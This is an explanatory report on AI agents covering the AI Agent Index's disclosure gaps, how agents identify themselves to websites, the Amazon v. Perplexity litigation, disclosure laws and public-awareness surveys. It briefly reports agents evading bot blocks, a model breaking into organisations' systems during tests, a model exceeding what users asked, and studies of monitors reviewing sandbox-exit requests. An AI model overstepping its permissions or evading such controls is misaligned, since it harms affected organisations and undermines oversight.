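| Agent builder | The scaffold, templates and default permissions | How the developer trained the model, and how each customer uses the agent |
| Deploying business | Which data the agent can reach, what starts it and who approves its actions | Why the model acts as it does, and often its test results |
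| User | The request and any approvals | Most of the steps between request and result |

Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single party bears clear responsibility. That describes the practical difficulty well, but it doesn't excuse everyone. It is often easy to identify which party can prevent a failure with the least effort. HubSpot, for example, could keep a copy of every changed record, which would help no matter which of the four made the mistake. Dividing duties this way only works if each party passes on what it knows, and the Index suggests that many don't, at least in public.

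### How far to trust the Index

The Index is good evidence about disclosure but much weaker evidence about safety. It uses "None found" when there was no public information to be found, and "None" only when something was confirmed to be absent. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private. Firms that sell to businesses may also share test reports with customers under confidentiality agreements, which would make workplace agents look worse than they are. The Index found a documented safety framework for only one of the five agents from Chinese-incorporated companies, but the other four may have frameworks that aren't public.

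An agent with every field filled in could still be easy to hijack, because the researchers recorded the safeguards that companies described but did not check whether they worked. The average completed field is also only 14 words long.

The low response rate leaves more room for error, since a company that didn't reply may have had nothing to correct or may have ignored the email. The selection also favours large companies and well-known products, so the figures may not apply to small developers. The findings describe the products as of 31 December 2025 and may be out of date, because the products change every month.

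Since then, Anthropic has reported its prompt injection results separately for coding, browsing and screen control, and published how often Claude Code's auto mode misses dangerous actions. OpenAI has published tests of the agent that reviews Codex's requests to leave its sandbox. These disclosures cover working agents as well as models, which the Index had found missing. Among outside groups, METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk report and, with Redwood Research, studied OpenAI's monitoring.

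Much of the new public information about Comet has come from lawsuits instead. In August, a federal appeals court described how Comet's agent communicates with Perplexity's servers. A class action disputes whether the setting that controls access to a user's browsing history works (Chen, 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*). This is only an allegation, but customers could have checked it against an independent test of the setting if Perplexity had published one. HubSpot may also have published more since the Index closed, so neither company's entry should be treated as a current rating.

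### How an agent can identify itself to a website

When the traveller's agent opens the airline's site, the airline may want to know whether the visitor is the traveller, her agent or a thief with her password. Websites have several ways to find out, but most are easy to defeat.

Requests to a website normally carry a user-agent string, a short text that names the software making the request. Any program can copy another's string. Six agents in the Index used strings resembling those of Google's Chrome browser and connected from ordinary home or local addresses, so they looked like human visitors. For seven agents, the developers published a stable string and a list of the network addresses the agent uses. An address is harder to fake than a string, but the list doesn't help identify an agent that runs on the user's own computer and shares the user's address.

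A site can also post a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated visitors it doesn't want. Compliance is voluntary, and the file was designed for crawlers that collect pages, not for agents that carry out tasks for users. Perplexity argues that an agent fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant, so the file shouldn't apply to it. Browser Use, another developer in the Index, advertises that its agent can get past systems that block bots.

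Signed requests are much stronger evidence. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the Index that used them. They follow an internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures, or RFC 9421, and work like this:

1. The developer creates a pair of matching digital keys. It publishes one and keeps the other secret.
2. Each time the agent contacts a website, its software uses the secret key to sign parts of the request, such as the site's name and the time.
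3. The website checks the signature against the published key. If someone without the secret key made the signature, or changed the signed parts, the check fails.
4. The website decides whether to admit the agent, limit what it can do or turn it away.

A valid signature shows which developer's system sent the request, but not that the user approved the purchase or that the agent hasn't been hijacked. Signing is also harder for an agent that runs on the user's computer, because anyone who extracted the secret key from one copy could impersonate every copy. The developer can keep the key on its own servers and sign from there, but it then learns more about which sites its users visit.

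Many developers also have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, because a site that can recognise an agent can block it.

### Amazon against Perplexity

In the best-known legal dispute about agents, Amazon wants Perplexity's Comet to identify itself when it shops in the Amazon store, and to stay out if Amazon refuses it access. Perplexity says its users are entitled to send an assistant of their choice.

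Amazon says it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet made shopping worse and that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon sued in November. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying (Insurance Journal, 2025).

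On 9 March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if the customers had. The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold eight days later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and cancelled it on 4 August.

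The appeal depended on the meaning of "access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports how the court described the technology. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer. When the user asks its agent to find something, the agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Every request to Amazon comes from the user's browser. The court concluded that the agent is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

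Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the ruling left open claims based on contracts or on Amazon's terms of service. It also left open whether a company would be liable if its agent had more autonomy or if its servers contacted the website directly. A court could therefore rule differently on an agent that browses from its developer's own virtual computer, as ChatGPT Agent does. That would be odd, because ChatGPT Agent is the one that signs its requests.

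The court also weighed the harm on each side, and found Amazon's evidence weak and its security concerns unconvincing. It said a ban would "impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The appeals court's August ruling depended on the finding that Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's directly, so evidence against that finding could change the outcome. The appeal concerned only a temporary order, and the court had sent the case back to the district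 court, which still had to decide whether Comet may shop at Amazon.

Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's agent Muse the day before. Amazon told reporters that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. In *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Manic (2026) points out that Amazon couldn't use robots.txt to block Muse because Muse had no user-agent string to list in the file.

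Amazon has a fair case for requiring agents to identify themselves, since a shop that can't recognise agents can't easily tell a legitimate one from a fraudster's. It has a weaker case for refusing agents that customers have chosen. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised suggestions on its pages, but some customers may be glad to skip them. Signed requests would let Amazon recognise an agent, but a court or a legislature will have to decide whether Amazon can refuse a customer's chosen agent.

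### What the law now requires

Several laws require disclosure by companies that make or use agents, although few were written with agents in mind.

| Law | In force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 | Model developers must give technical information to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents |
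| California's bot law | 1 July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to deceive people in California about its being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | May 2024, amended May 2025 | A business must tell a consumer who clearly asks that she is dealing with generative AI. Some licensed professions must say so without being asked |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | A business must disclose a chatbot that could mislead a reasonable customer into thinking it is human |
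| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Large developers will have similar duties, and must report safety incidents within 72 hours |

The traveller's errand shows how much these laws leave out. When her agent fills in the airline's form, it deals with a website, not a person, so the Article 50 duty to inform people doesn't obviously apply. The email to the hotel is a harder case, because a receptionist will read it and may reply. If the agent then keeps replying, the receptionist has a good claim to know it is an AI, but it is less clear that one message sent in the traveller's name counts as direct interaction.

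The frontier laws in California and New York have a different gap. California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. It generally doesn't cover a company that builds an agent on someone else's model, even if the agent has far more access to customers' data than the model's developer does. The European rules on sharing technical information address the split in responsibility between model developers and agent builders more directly, but most of that information goes to builders and regulators, not the public.

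None of the laws in the table requires a company to publish a system card for an agent, or requires an agent to sign its requests to websites. The American state laws also face political opposition. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order can't itself repeal a state law.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work specifically on agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers how to secure them, including against prompt injection. In February, the centre launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote shared technical standards and research on security and identity. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how organisations can identify agents, limit what they may do and record whose authority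 they act under. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. Even before any law requires identification, a common standard could make it more practical, because a signature that only one company's agent uses does little to help a website.

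## What does the public know about agents?

Almost every adult in the United States and Britain has heard of AI, but there is very little direct evidence of how many have heard of AI agents or know what they are. Pollsters have learned more about whether people would let an agent act for them. Most people are reluctant, especially to let one spend money, but the results vary widely with how the question is worded, and some respondents may not have known what an agent was.

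### Four meanings of awareness

Someone who says the public is unaware of agents could mean any of four things:

- *Hearing the term:* whether a person recognises the phrase "AI agent".
- *Knowing what it means:* whether she could explain, at least roughly, how an agent differs from a chatbot.
- *Knowingly using one:* whether she has given an agent a job and realised that it was acting for her.
- *Feeling its effects:* whether an agent has done something that affected her, even if she didn't notice.

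Using an agent, being affected by one and understanding the term don't always go together. The traveller who had her flight moved to Friday has used an agent, but she may think of it as "ChatGPT" and never have heard the term. The hotel receptionist who reads the agent's email has been affected by an agent but may not know it. Someone who follows business news may see the term every day and think it means a better chatbot.

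Four surveys provide most of the evidence. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. DSIT (2026), the UK's science and technology department, surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026, choosing addresses at random. YouGov (2026), a polling company, asked 1,000 Americans five questions on 7 April. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reports on a survey of 7,675 American adults in June, published by the public relations firm Channel V Media.

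| Meaning of awareness | Closest question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the term | DSIT: had people heard of workplace AI that acts on its own? | Describes the systems without using the word "agent" |
| Knowing what it means | YouGov: what does "LLM" stand for? | Tests a different term |
| Knowingly using one | Epoch AI/Ipsos, DSIT and Channel V Media: have people used one? | Respondents largely decide what counts |
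| Feeling its effects | Pew Research Center: how often do people think they interact with AI? | Covers all AI, and people can't report what they didn't notice |

### Why awareness of AI can't stand in for awareness of agents

In Pew Research Center's February survey, 96% of American adults had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 49% used chatbots. None of the published questions was about agents. The closest item, in a question about what chatbot users use chatbots for, was "tasks at work", which could mean anything from checking a paragraph to leaving an agent running overnight. Pew held some questions back, so it may have asked about agents and not yet published the answers.

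Awareness of one kind of AI can lag well behind awareness of AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows that in August 2024, 94% of adults had heard of AI but only 72% had heard of chatbots, even though ChatGPT had been out for 21 months. By February 2026, 87% had heard of chatbots. The gap is probably larger for agents, which are newer and used by far fewer people, but its size can't be estimated from these figures.

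The survey asked respondents for the first type of AI that came to mind, and 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% named agents. These answers show what people associate with AI rather than what they have heard of, since fewer than 0.5% also named driverless cars, and far more Americans than that have surely heard of those.

International figures have the same problem. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. According to NewscastStudio's *Public use of generative AI grows* (2025), 90% of respondents knew of at least one generative AI tool, up from 78% a year earlier. The 90% would include anyone who recognised only the name ChatGPT.

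### Surveys that come closer

DSIT's survey comes closest to measuring whether people have heard of agents. DSIT asked about AI systems in the workplace that can "make decisions and take actions on their own", such as setting goals and starting new tasks. Respondents could say they had used such systems, had heard of them but never used them, or had never heard of them. The main report gives only the share who had used them in the previous three months, which was 19% of all adults. At least 19% therefore recognised the description, but the share who had never heard of such systems would be a more useful measure of awareness.

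The 19% is surprisingly high. Only about 60% of British adults have a job, so if nearly all of these users were workers, almost a third of workers had used an AI system that acts on its own. In Epoch AI's March survey, only about 4.5% of American adults said they had used an agent, and British workplaces are unlikely to have been that far ahead. Some people probably thought the description also fit older software, such as a program that draws up shifts or assigns deliveries. The description leaves out agents that people use at home, such as one that books a trip.

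Other large surveys use broader terms. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 American citizens in early April, lists 23 things people might have used AI for. They include writing an email and recommending a product, but not sending the email or buying the product. YouGov didn't report another 58 questions from the poll, so it's unclear whether the poll asked about agents. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) asked 2,000 people in the UK about AI, generally using the phrase "AI tools". Among the workers who used them, 16% had automated repetitive tasks such as data entry, but some may have used a chatbot and a spreadsheet rather than an agent.

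Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes agentic AI as systems that "plan, make decisions, and execute tasks without constant human input". A survey could use this definition. But Ofcom's summary of its research on adults, *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), reports "rapid adoption of AI tools", a category too broad to show how many people know about agents.

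Evidence on whether people understand the term is even scarcer. YouGov asked people in its April poll to say, without looking it up, what a related term, "LLM", stands for. Only 34% chose "large language model", and 48% weren't sure. Even among daily AI users, 41% got it right, so regular use doesn't seem to teach people much of the vocabulary. The same may well be true of people who use agents. But an abbreviation is a poor test of understanding, since someone can know what the letters stand for without knowing what a language model does, or the reverse.

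National Research Group, a market research company, found that most AI users don't really know what AI is or what it could do for them beyond basic search, according to MediaPost's *Growth Of Sophisticated AI Use By Consumers Lags* (2026). If so, many of them probably don't know that it can act for them. But this is an inference from what they know about AI in general, and a direct question about agents would be much better evidence.

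### What low use can show

Because people have been asked so few direct questions about agents, the case for limited awareness depends partly on low use. If only about one American adult in twenty had knowingly used an agent by March, most people could not have learned about agents from experience. But they may still have heard of them. In DSIT's survey, for instance, 94% of adults had heard of 5G, the mobile phone technology, but only 60% said they used it.

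The department's 5G question would also be a good model for a question about agents. Respondents chose one of five answers:

1. They had heard of 5G and already used it.
2. They knew what it was and were interested in getting it soon.
3. They knew what it was but weren't interested.
4. They had heard of it but weren't sure what it was.
5. They had not heard of it.

A single, similar question about AI agents would distinguish between having heard the term, knowing what it means and having used an agent. It would still rely on people to judge for themselves whether they know what an agent is. A pollster could check that by describing two systems, one that suggests a flight and one that books it, and asking which is an agent.

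### Meeting an agent without knowing it

No survey in this report measures how many people have been affected by an agent. Someone who phones an airline may talk to a voice agent, and a patient may wait for an insurance approval that an agent prepared. Neither would necessarily know, since most products in the AI Agent Index did not disclose by default that they were AI.

Pew Research Center asked people how often they think they interact with AI, and 36% said several times a day or more. The answers cover everything from search summaries to film recommendations, and include only the interactions people noticed or guessed at.

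In YouGov's early April poll, 31% of respondents thought they could always or usually tell a real person's voice from an AI-generated one, and 25% thought they could do the same with text. The poll didn't test their ability, so the true figures could be higher or lower. But the answers suggest that many people who deal with an agent by phone or email would be unsure whether it was a person.

A company's records could provide a better measure. An airline knows which callers spoke to its voice agent, so it could ask a random sample of them whether they had talked to a person or a machine. That would show how often callers spoke to an agent without realising it, though only for one company.

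### Would people let an agent act for them?

Pollsters have asked much more directly about willingness to delegate. Besides YouGov and Channel V Media, two other companies have published figures. The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed people in the UK. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports on an October survey by Conjointly, a market research firm in Sydney.

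| Survey | Who answered | What the question was about | Result | Publisher and possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2025 | 1,187 UK adults | Tasks they would never trust AI with | 72% chose acting for them without approval of each action | A polling company, with no obvious interest in the result |
| YouGov, April 2026 | 1,000 Americans | How much an AI agent could spend without their final approval | 56% would not let it shop for them at all | The same company, for interviews recorded at an AI conference |
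| EY, published May 2026 | People in the UK | Relying on "fully autonomous, agent-led systems" | 14% would be comfortable | A consultancy with a commercial interest in AI adoption |
| Channel V Media, June 2026 | 7,675 US adults | Everyday tasks they would let an agent do | 40% chose at least one | A public relations firm that sells AI-related services |
| Conjointly, October 2026 | 1,442 Australian adults | Using a personal AI agent | 26% would consider it, 51% would not and 23% were unsure | A market research firm, with no obvious interest in the result |

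In its American poll, YouGov asked about using "an AI agent to shop for you" without explaining what an agent was. Besides the 56% who refused altogether, 24% wanted to approve every purchase and 10% would let the agent spend more than $25 without asking. The people who wanted to approve every purchase were still open to using an agent. The traveller's agent could do everything up to the payment page and still meet their condition.

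Some of the 56% may be rejecting AI in general rather than agents in particular. In YouGov's other poll that month, 33% of Americans said they had never used AI for product recommendations and would not consider it. Those people are unlikely to let AI buy things for them. The two polls had different respondents, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but much of the refusal probably has nothing to do with whether the AI acts or only advises.

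People who had used AI to find recipes were more open to letting an agent shop. Only 34% of them ruled it out, and 22% would let an agent spend more than $25 without approval. YouGov suggests that low-risk uses like this may build confidence. But people who already like AI are more likely both to ask it for recipes and to let it shop, so using it for recipes may have had no effect. The comparison also involves only about 190 people.

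In the UK poll, YouGov found that 72% would never trust AI to act for them without their approval of each action, but only 42% would never trust it to make travel decisions. An AI that moved someone's flight without checking with them would be doing both. Many people evidently reject the general idea of an AI acting alone but don't rule out a particular task when asked about it. The poll also found that 14% trusted AI to make decisions or take actions (1% a lot and 13% somewhat), although YouGov's list of key findings gives 18%.

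Conjointly's Australian respondents made sharp distinctions between tasks. They said which of ten activities they would let an agent carry out without checking with them first:

| Task | Would allow it unchecked |
|---|---|
| Adding items to a shopping list | 25% |
| Negotiating a lower bill | 19% |
| Managing a calendar | 17% |
| Making a restaurant reservation | 17% |
| Booking flights or holidays | 8% |
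| Making a purchase | 7% |

Half of respondents would not let an agent do any of the ten tasks. The order of the tasks mostly follows how serious a mistake would be and how easily people could undo it. Negotiating a bill is a partial exception because an agent could agree to a worse contract, but people may have thought only of the saving.

Most respondents had probably never used an agent, so all these answers are predictions, and people may behave differently once they have one. Claude Code users, for instance, could review each action and approved almost every request. They were mostly programmers who had chosen to use an agent, so their behavior is weak evidence of how the general public would behave. But it does show that people who want the right to approve an agent's actions may not use it carefully.

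### How single ticks add up to 40%

According to Rijo, Channel V Media found that 8% of American adults used agentic AI, 18% thought agents were a good idea and 40% would let one do at least one everyday task. So at least 22% of adults would let an agent do an everyday task without having called agents a good idea.

The 40% is high because it includes anyone who ticked at least one task. The most popular task was booking a restaurant (12%), followed by grocery shopping (11%) and running a smart home (10%). Together, these three could account for at most 33% of adults, so the total must draw on at least four tasks. If the same people had ticked every task, the total would have been 12%.

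A longer list therefore produces a larger total even if people's attitudes stay the same. Suppose 8% of people would delegate any given task, and ticking one task made no difference to the chance of ticking another. The share who tick at least one of *n* tasks is then 1 − 0.92ⁿ:

| Tasks on the list | Share who tick at least one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 22% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 63% |
| 20 | 81% |

Real answers overlap more than this, because someone who would let an agent book a table is more likely to let it buy groceries too. The total therefore grows more slowly as the list gets longer, but it still grows. Channel V Media hasn't disclosed how many tasks it listed, how it worded them or how it explained agents to respondents, so nobody outside the firm can tell how much of the 40% comes from the length of the list. The 12% is much more useful for a restaurant chain deciding whether to prepare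 for agents.

Conjointly's results show the same effect. Only 26% of Australians would consider using a personal agent, yet up to half would let an agent do at least one of the ten tasks unchecked. The exact size of the second group depends on how many people gave no clear answer.

The 8% for current use also needs caution. It is higher than the roughly 4.5% of adults in Epoch AI's March survey who had ever used an agent. Use may have grown by June, but the undisclosed definition could explain the difference just as well. Channel V Media's email to journalists put the figure at 7%, which its press release gave as the rate among employees. The firm hasn't explained the discrepancy. Epoch AI, by contrast, publishes its questionnaires and data, as it notes in *One in five workers delegate work to AI*.

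Channel V Media sells "AI visibility" services, which help companies with how AI systems describe them. It benefits if brands believe that agents will soon choose products for shoppers, and the 40% figure supports that belief far better than the 8% or 18% figures. But the firm also published the lower figures, and another company, Prosper Insights & Analytics, carried out the survey. With 7,675 respondents, the sampling error is only about one percentage point if the sample is representative, so the missing definitions are the bigger problem.

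Forty-one percent were unsure whether agents were a good idea, which is perhaps the most informative figure about awareness. Many of them probably didn't know enough to have an opinion, though some may know a lot about agents and see both sides. In Australia, 23% were unsure whether they would consider using an agent.

### Differences between countries and age groups

Only Conjointly asked the same questions in two countries. Of 1,385 American adults, 32% would consider a personal agent, compared with 26% in Australia, and 40% would not let an agent do any of the ten tasks unchecked, compared with 50% in Australia. Americans seem somewhat more willing to use agents, and if the samples were comparable, the differences are too large for chance alone to explain.

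Comparing different companies' surveys is much riskier. Conjointly's result means that up to 60% of Americans would allow at least one task, while Channel V Media's figure is 40%. The gap of up to 20 points is twice the 10-point difference Conjointly found between Americans and Australians on the same question. YouGov's 72% and 56% therefore don't show that the British are more wary than Americans, since one question was about any action and the other was about shopping.

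Age differences are larger, although they depend on what the pollster measured.

| Measure | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Knew a lot or a fair amount about AI (UK, DSIT) | 84% of those aged 16 to 19 | 19% of those aged 75 to 84 |
| Knew what "LLM" stands for (US, YouGov) | 60% of Generation Z | 18% of baby boomers |
| Would consider a personal AI agent (Australia, Conjointly) | 38% of those under 30 | 12% of those over 55 |

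Knowledge of AI falls gradually with age in the UK, but in Australia willingness to use an agent drops mainly after 55. Among Australians aged 30 to 55, 34% would consider using one, slightly below the share of under-30s. Among those over 55, 65% would not trust an agent with any of the ten tasks.

Younger people know more about agents but don't have much trust in them. In YouGov's UK poll, 20% of people aged 18 to 24 had some trust in AI to make decisions or take actions, only six points more than adults as a whole, and 56% didn't trust it. Teaching people more about agents might therefore not make them much more willing to use one, but a comparison of age groups can't settle that because younger and older adults differ in many other ways.

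## Why is public awareness limited, and does it matter?

Few people know about AI agents, probably because agents are new, they were expensive and awkward to set up until 2026, and many people encounter them inside familiar products. No survey has tested these explanations against each other, so nobody knows how much each one contributes. Whether the gap matters depends on what people don't know. Users need to know when a request will lead to an action, but companies and regulators could handle much of the rest.

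Three press accounts from 2026 helped shape the discussion. In February, The Atlantic's *The Post-Chatbot Era Has Begun* described Americans living in "parallel AI universes," where most people knew ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries while hobbyists used agents to finish months of work in an afternoon. In April, Axios' *The three realities of AI* divided people into power users, doubters and resisters. In July, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* described a class divide between people who operate the newest models and people who notice only a smarter search bar.

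These are observations by people close to the industry, not measurements. The Atlantic's reporter uses Claude Code. Axios quotes Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, and Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who said he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to agents. They know the products well but don't see a representative sample of the public. Axios also describes resisters, who understand AI and want no part of it, so some people avoid AI for reasons other than lack of awareness.

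### Price and set-up

The Atlantic pointed out that agents such as Claude Code and Codex typically cost money, while ChatGPT has a free version. Its reporter had to run Claude Code from the command line, and it wasn't always obvious how to phrase a request.

Price was a barrier. According to Axios, OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers in July among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or about one in 18. But OpenAI has since made its agents much cheaper to try.

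| Date | OpenAI agent | Cheapest access |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | $200 a month |
| February 2026 | Codex | Free, for a limited time |
| July 2026 | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Free, in the desktop app |
| September 2026 | Dots | $100 a month |
| December 2026 | Dots | $20 a month |

OpenAI announced the February offer in *Introducing the Codex app* and the July one in *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work*. Dots is a personal agent that keeps working in the background, gathering information and operating websites. 自由時報's *ChatGPT Dots開放Plus用戶！AI代理大戰升溫 Meta、Google、Claude、Grok各有優勢* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that its price fell. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI limited Dots at first because it needs so much computing, and that the company credits more efficient models for the wider release.

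Use grew as the barriers fell, although the launch publicity may have helped as much as the lower price. In September, Codex and ChatGPT Work combined still had only about 3% as many weekly users as ChatGPT, even though most other ChatGPT users could have tried an agent for free. Price therefore explains why few people had used agents by early 2026 much better than it explains why so few use them now.

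Free access also has limits. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* says that a long task can use far more of a user's allowance than a short request. Free accounts can't run Codex in the cloud, where it keeps working while the user's computer is asleep. According to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, free users could try ChatGPT Work at launch only on a Mac or Windows computer, so those who used ChatGPT only on a phone couldn't try it.

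Axios compares the divide with electricity in 1930, when nearly 90% of American urban homes had power but only about 10% of farms did. The comparison fits access better than awareness, because farming families without electricity generally knew what it was.

### Old chatbots and technical progress

Karpathy argued on X in April that many people tried the free version of ChatGPT in 2025 and still judge AI by it. He also argued that even paying subscribers may not notice much progress, because the most dramatic gains have come in programming, mathematics and research. Developers can train a model to program by rewarding it whenever its code passes a test, but they have no clear test for good writing or advice. Businesses also pay more for programming, so AI companies concentrate on it.

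Willison (2026) reports that in April, ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the text version and gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. Many people would assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. If it got a simple question wrong, they might think less of everything OpenAI makes.

Research makes this kind of generalising plausible. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people tended to see AI agents as a single intelligence, even when the evidence suggested otherwise. But people in those experiments also overestimated the agents' abilities compared with their own, so the same habit can make someone expect too much of AI.

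Karpathy was going by the posts in his own social media feed. His first point can't account for everyone, since about half of American adults weren't using chatbots in February. It also fits poorly with survey evidence, because people who regarded AI as a toy would be unlikely to expect it to reduce the number of jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, and about two-thirds expected that reduction.

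His second point has better support, because software work dominates most records of what agents do. This point also implies that free access won't close the gap by itself. Someone who opens Codex and asks for a recipe will see little that a chatbot couldn't do. The spread of agents into office work should weaken this explanation, since people can now watch an agent do a job they understand.

### Hidden agents and a vague word

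Agents also reach people through products they already use. OpenAI has put Chat, Work and Codex in one desktop app. In May, Google announced agents in its search service that scan the web for users and send them alerts, according to the essay *AI is causing a crisis of agency*. Axios says millions of people encounter AI without knowing it, for instance through customer-service bots, but gives no source for the number.

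People underestimate even their own deliberate use of AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports experiments in which participants used AI on simple tasks significantly more often than people had predicted for themselves. Someone who underestimates how often she consults AI probably won't notice an agent behind a search box, though the experiments didn't involve hidden agents.

The word "agent" doesn't help people much in understanding what agents are. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) introduced them as "chatbots that can take their own actions", which is a fair short definition but makes them sound like a minor variety of chatbot. Vendors add to the confusion by using the word loosely, and well-known agents such as Codex, Cowork and Dots don't have it in their names. A pollster could test how much the wording matters by asking half of a sample about "AI agents" and the other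 half about software that takes actions for them.

### The speed of change

Limited public awareness of agents is roughly what one would expect for such a new product. By December 2026, free ChatGPT accounts had included Codex for at most ten months. Public awareness of chatbots was still far from complete almost two years after ChatGPT's free launch.

The products also change while people are learning about them. On the same day in July, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work and announced the end of its Atlas browser. Even specialists find it hard to keep up. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, reports that Karpathy went from writing about 80% of his code to delegating about 80% of it, with the turning point in December 2025. Karpathy doubted that "a normal person" had realised how dramatic the change was, and said he felt nervous about falling behind.

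If awareness is low mainly because agents are new, it should rise without any campaign, as it did for chatbots. If agents stay hidden inside other products, many more people may use them without being able to say what they are. Pollsters could tell which is happening by asking the same questions about recognition and use every few months.

### What people could lose by not knowing

Agents can affect people who never chose to use one, such as the staff of the organisations whose systems Claude broke into during tests. Knowing more about agents wouldn't have protected those organisations. But awareness helps when a right depends on asking. Utah's disclosure law, for example, mostly protects customers who ask whether they are dealing with an AI, and customers who don't suspect it have no reason to ask.

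Users may also not realise that a request will trigger an action. The traveller might type "Friday would suit me better" as a passing remark and find that her agent has changed the flight. This risk grows as developers combine conversation and action in one product. Dots can now sign in to websites with a user's saved passwords, and Plus subscribers in the US can buy things within ChatGPT, according to Ortiz. Purchases need the user's approval, which should prevent the most expensive unintended actions. But Codex users can select "Approve for me" and leave many approvals to the automatic reviewer.

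This seems the strongest reason to care about the gap, because the misunderstanding can directly cause harm that the user could have prevented. Developers could help by showing users, before the agent starts, whether it will only answer or also change something.

The argument about voters is more speculative. Someone who thinks of AI as a source of answers may worry about false answers but never ask who should pay when software spends a customer's money by mistake. General survey questions can hide which kind of AI people have in mind. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Someone who agreed while thinking of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice might want quite different laws from someone who agreed while thinking of an agent that trades shares.

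### Why the gap may matter less

Most people can't explain how a lift's brakes work, and they don't need to, because somebody inspects the lift. Good regulation could protect people from agents in the same way, which is a good argument for making companies responsible instead of expecting every customer to study the technology. But this assumes that the rules exist, and current disclosure laws mostly cover models and chatbots. Even with good rules, people would still need to know what makes an agent act, though not how it works internally.

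Another reply is that the public is already worried enough. Axios cites Pew Research Center findings that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 16% expect it to benefit society over the next 20 years. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, although only 24% knew that language models work by prediction. Guessing among the three possible answers would have produced about 33%, so many people had a mistaken idea of how the models work.

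This shows that people don't need technical knowledge to want regulation, but their concern may be weak. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% of the sample signed when given the link at the end of the survey. Lawmakers also can't learn much from general concern about what to do about agents in particular. A person worried about losing her job might support retraining and have no opinion on whether an agent should identify itself.

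Sceptics can also reply that enthusiasts exaggerate. Karpathy gave them some support in October 2025, in an interview that ctoth shared as *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. He described a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. Within a few months he had handed most of his own coding to agents, and agents have since completed work as long as an 11-day mathematical proof. This has weakened doubts about what agents can do, but doubts about their reliability have more support, since OpenAI cancelled a model's release in September partly because it went beyond what users had asked.

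The benefits can also be smaller than they seem. *The efficiency-gain illusion* found that people saved no significant time by using AI for simple tasks, and that those who worked without it reported less mental effort. People who don't use AI for small chores may therefore be losing nothing. If so, an accurate public account of agents would also need to include the tasks they aren't worth using for.

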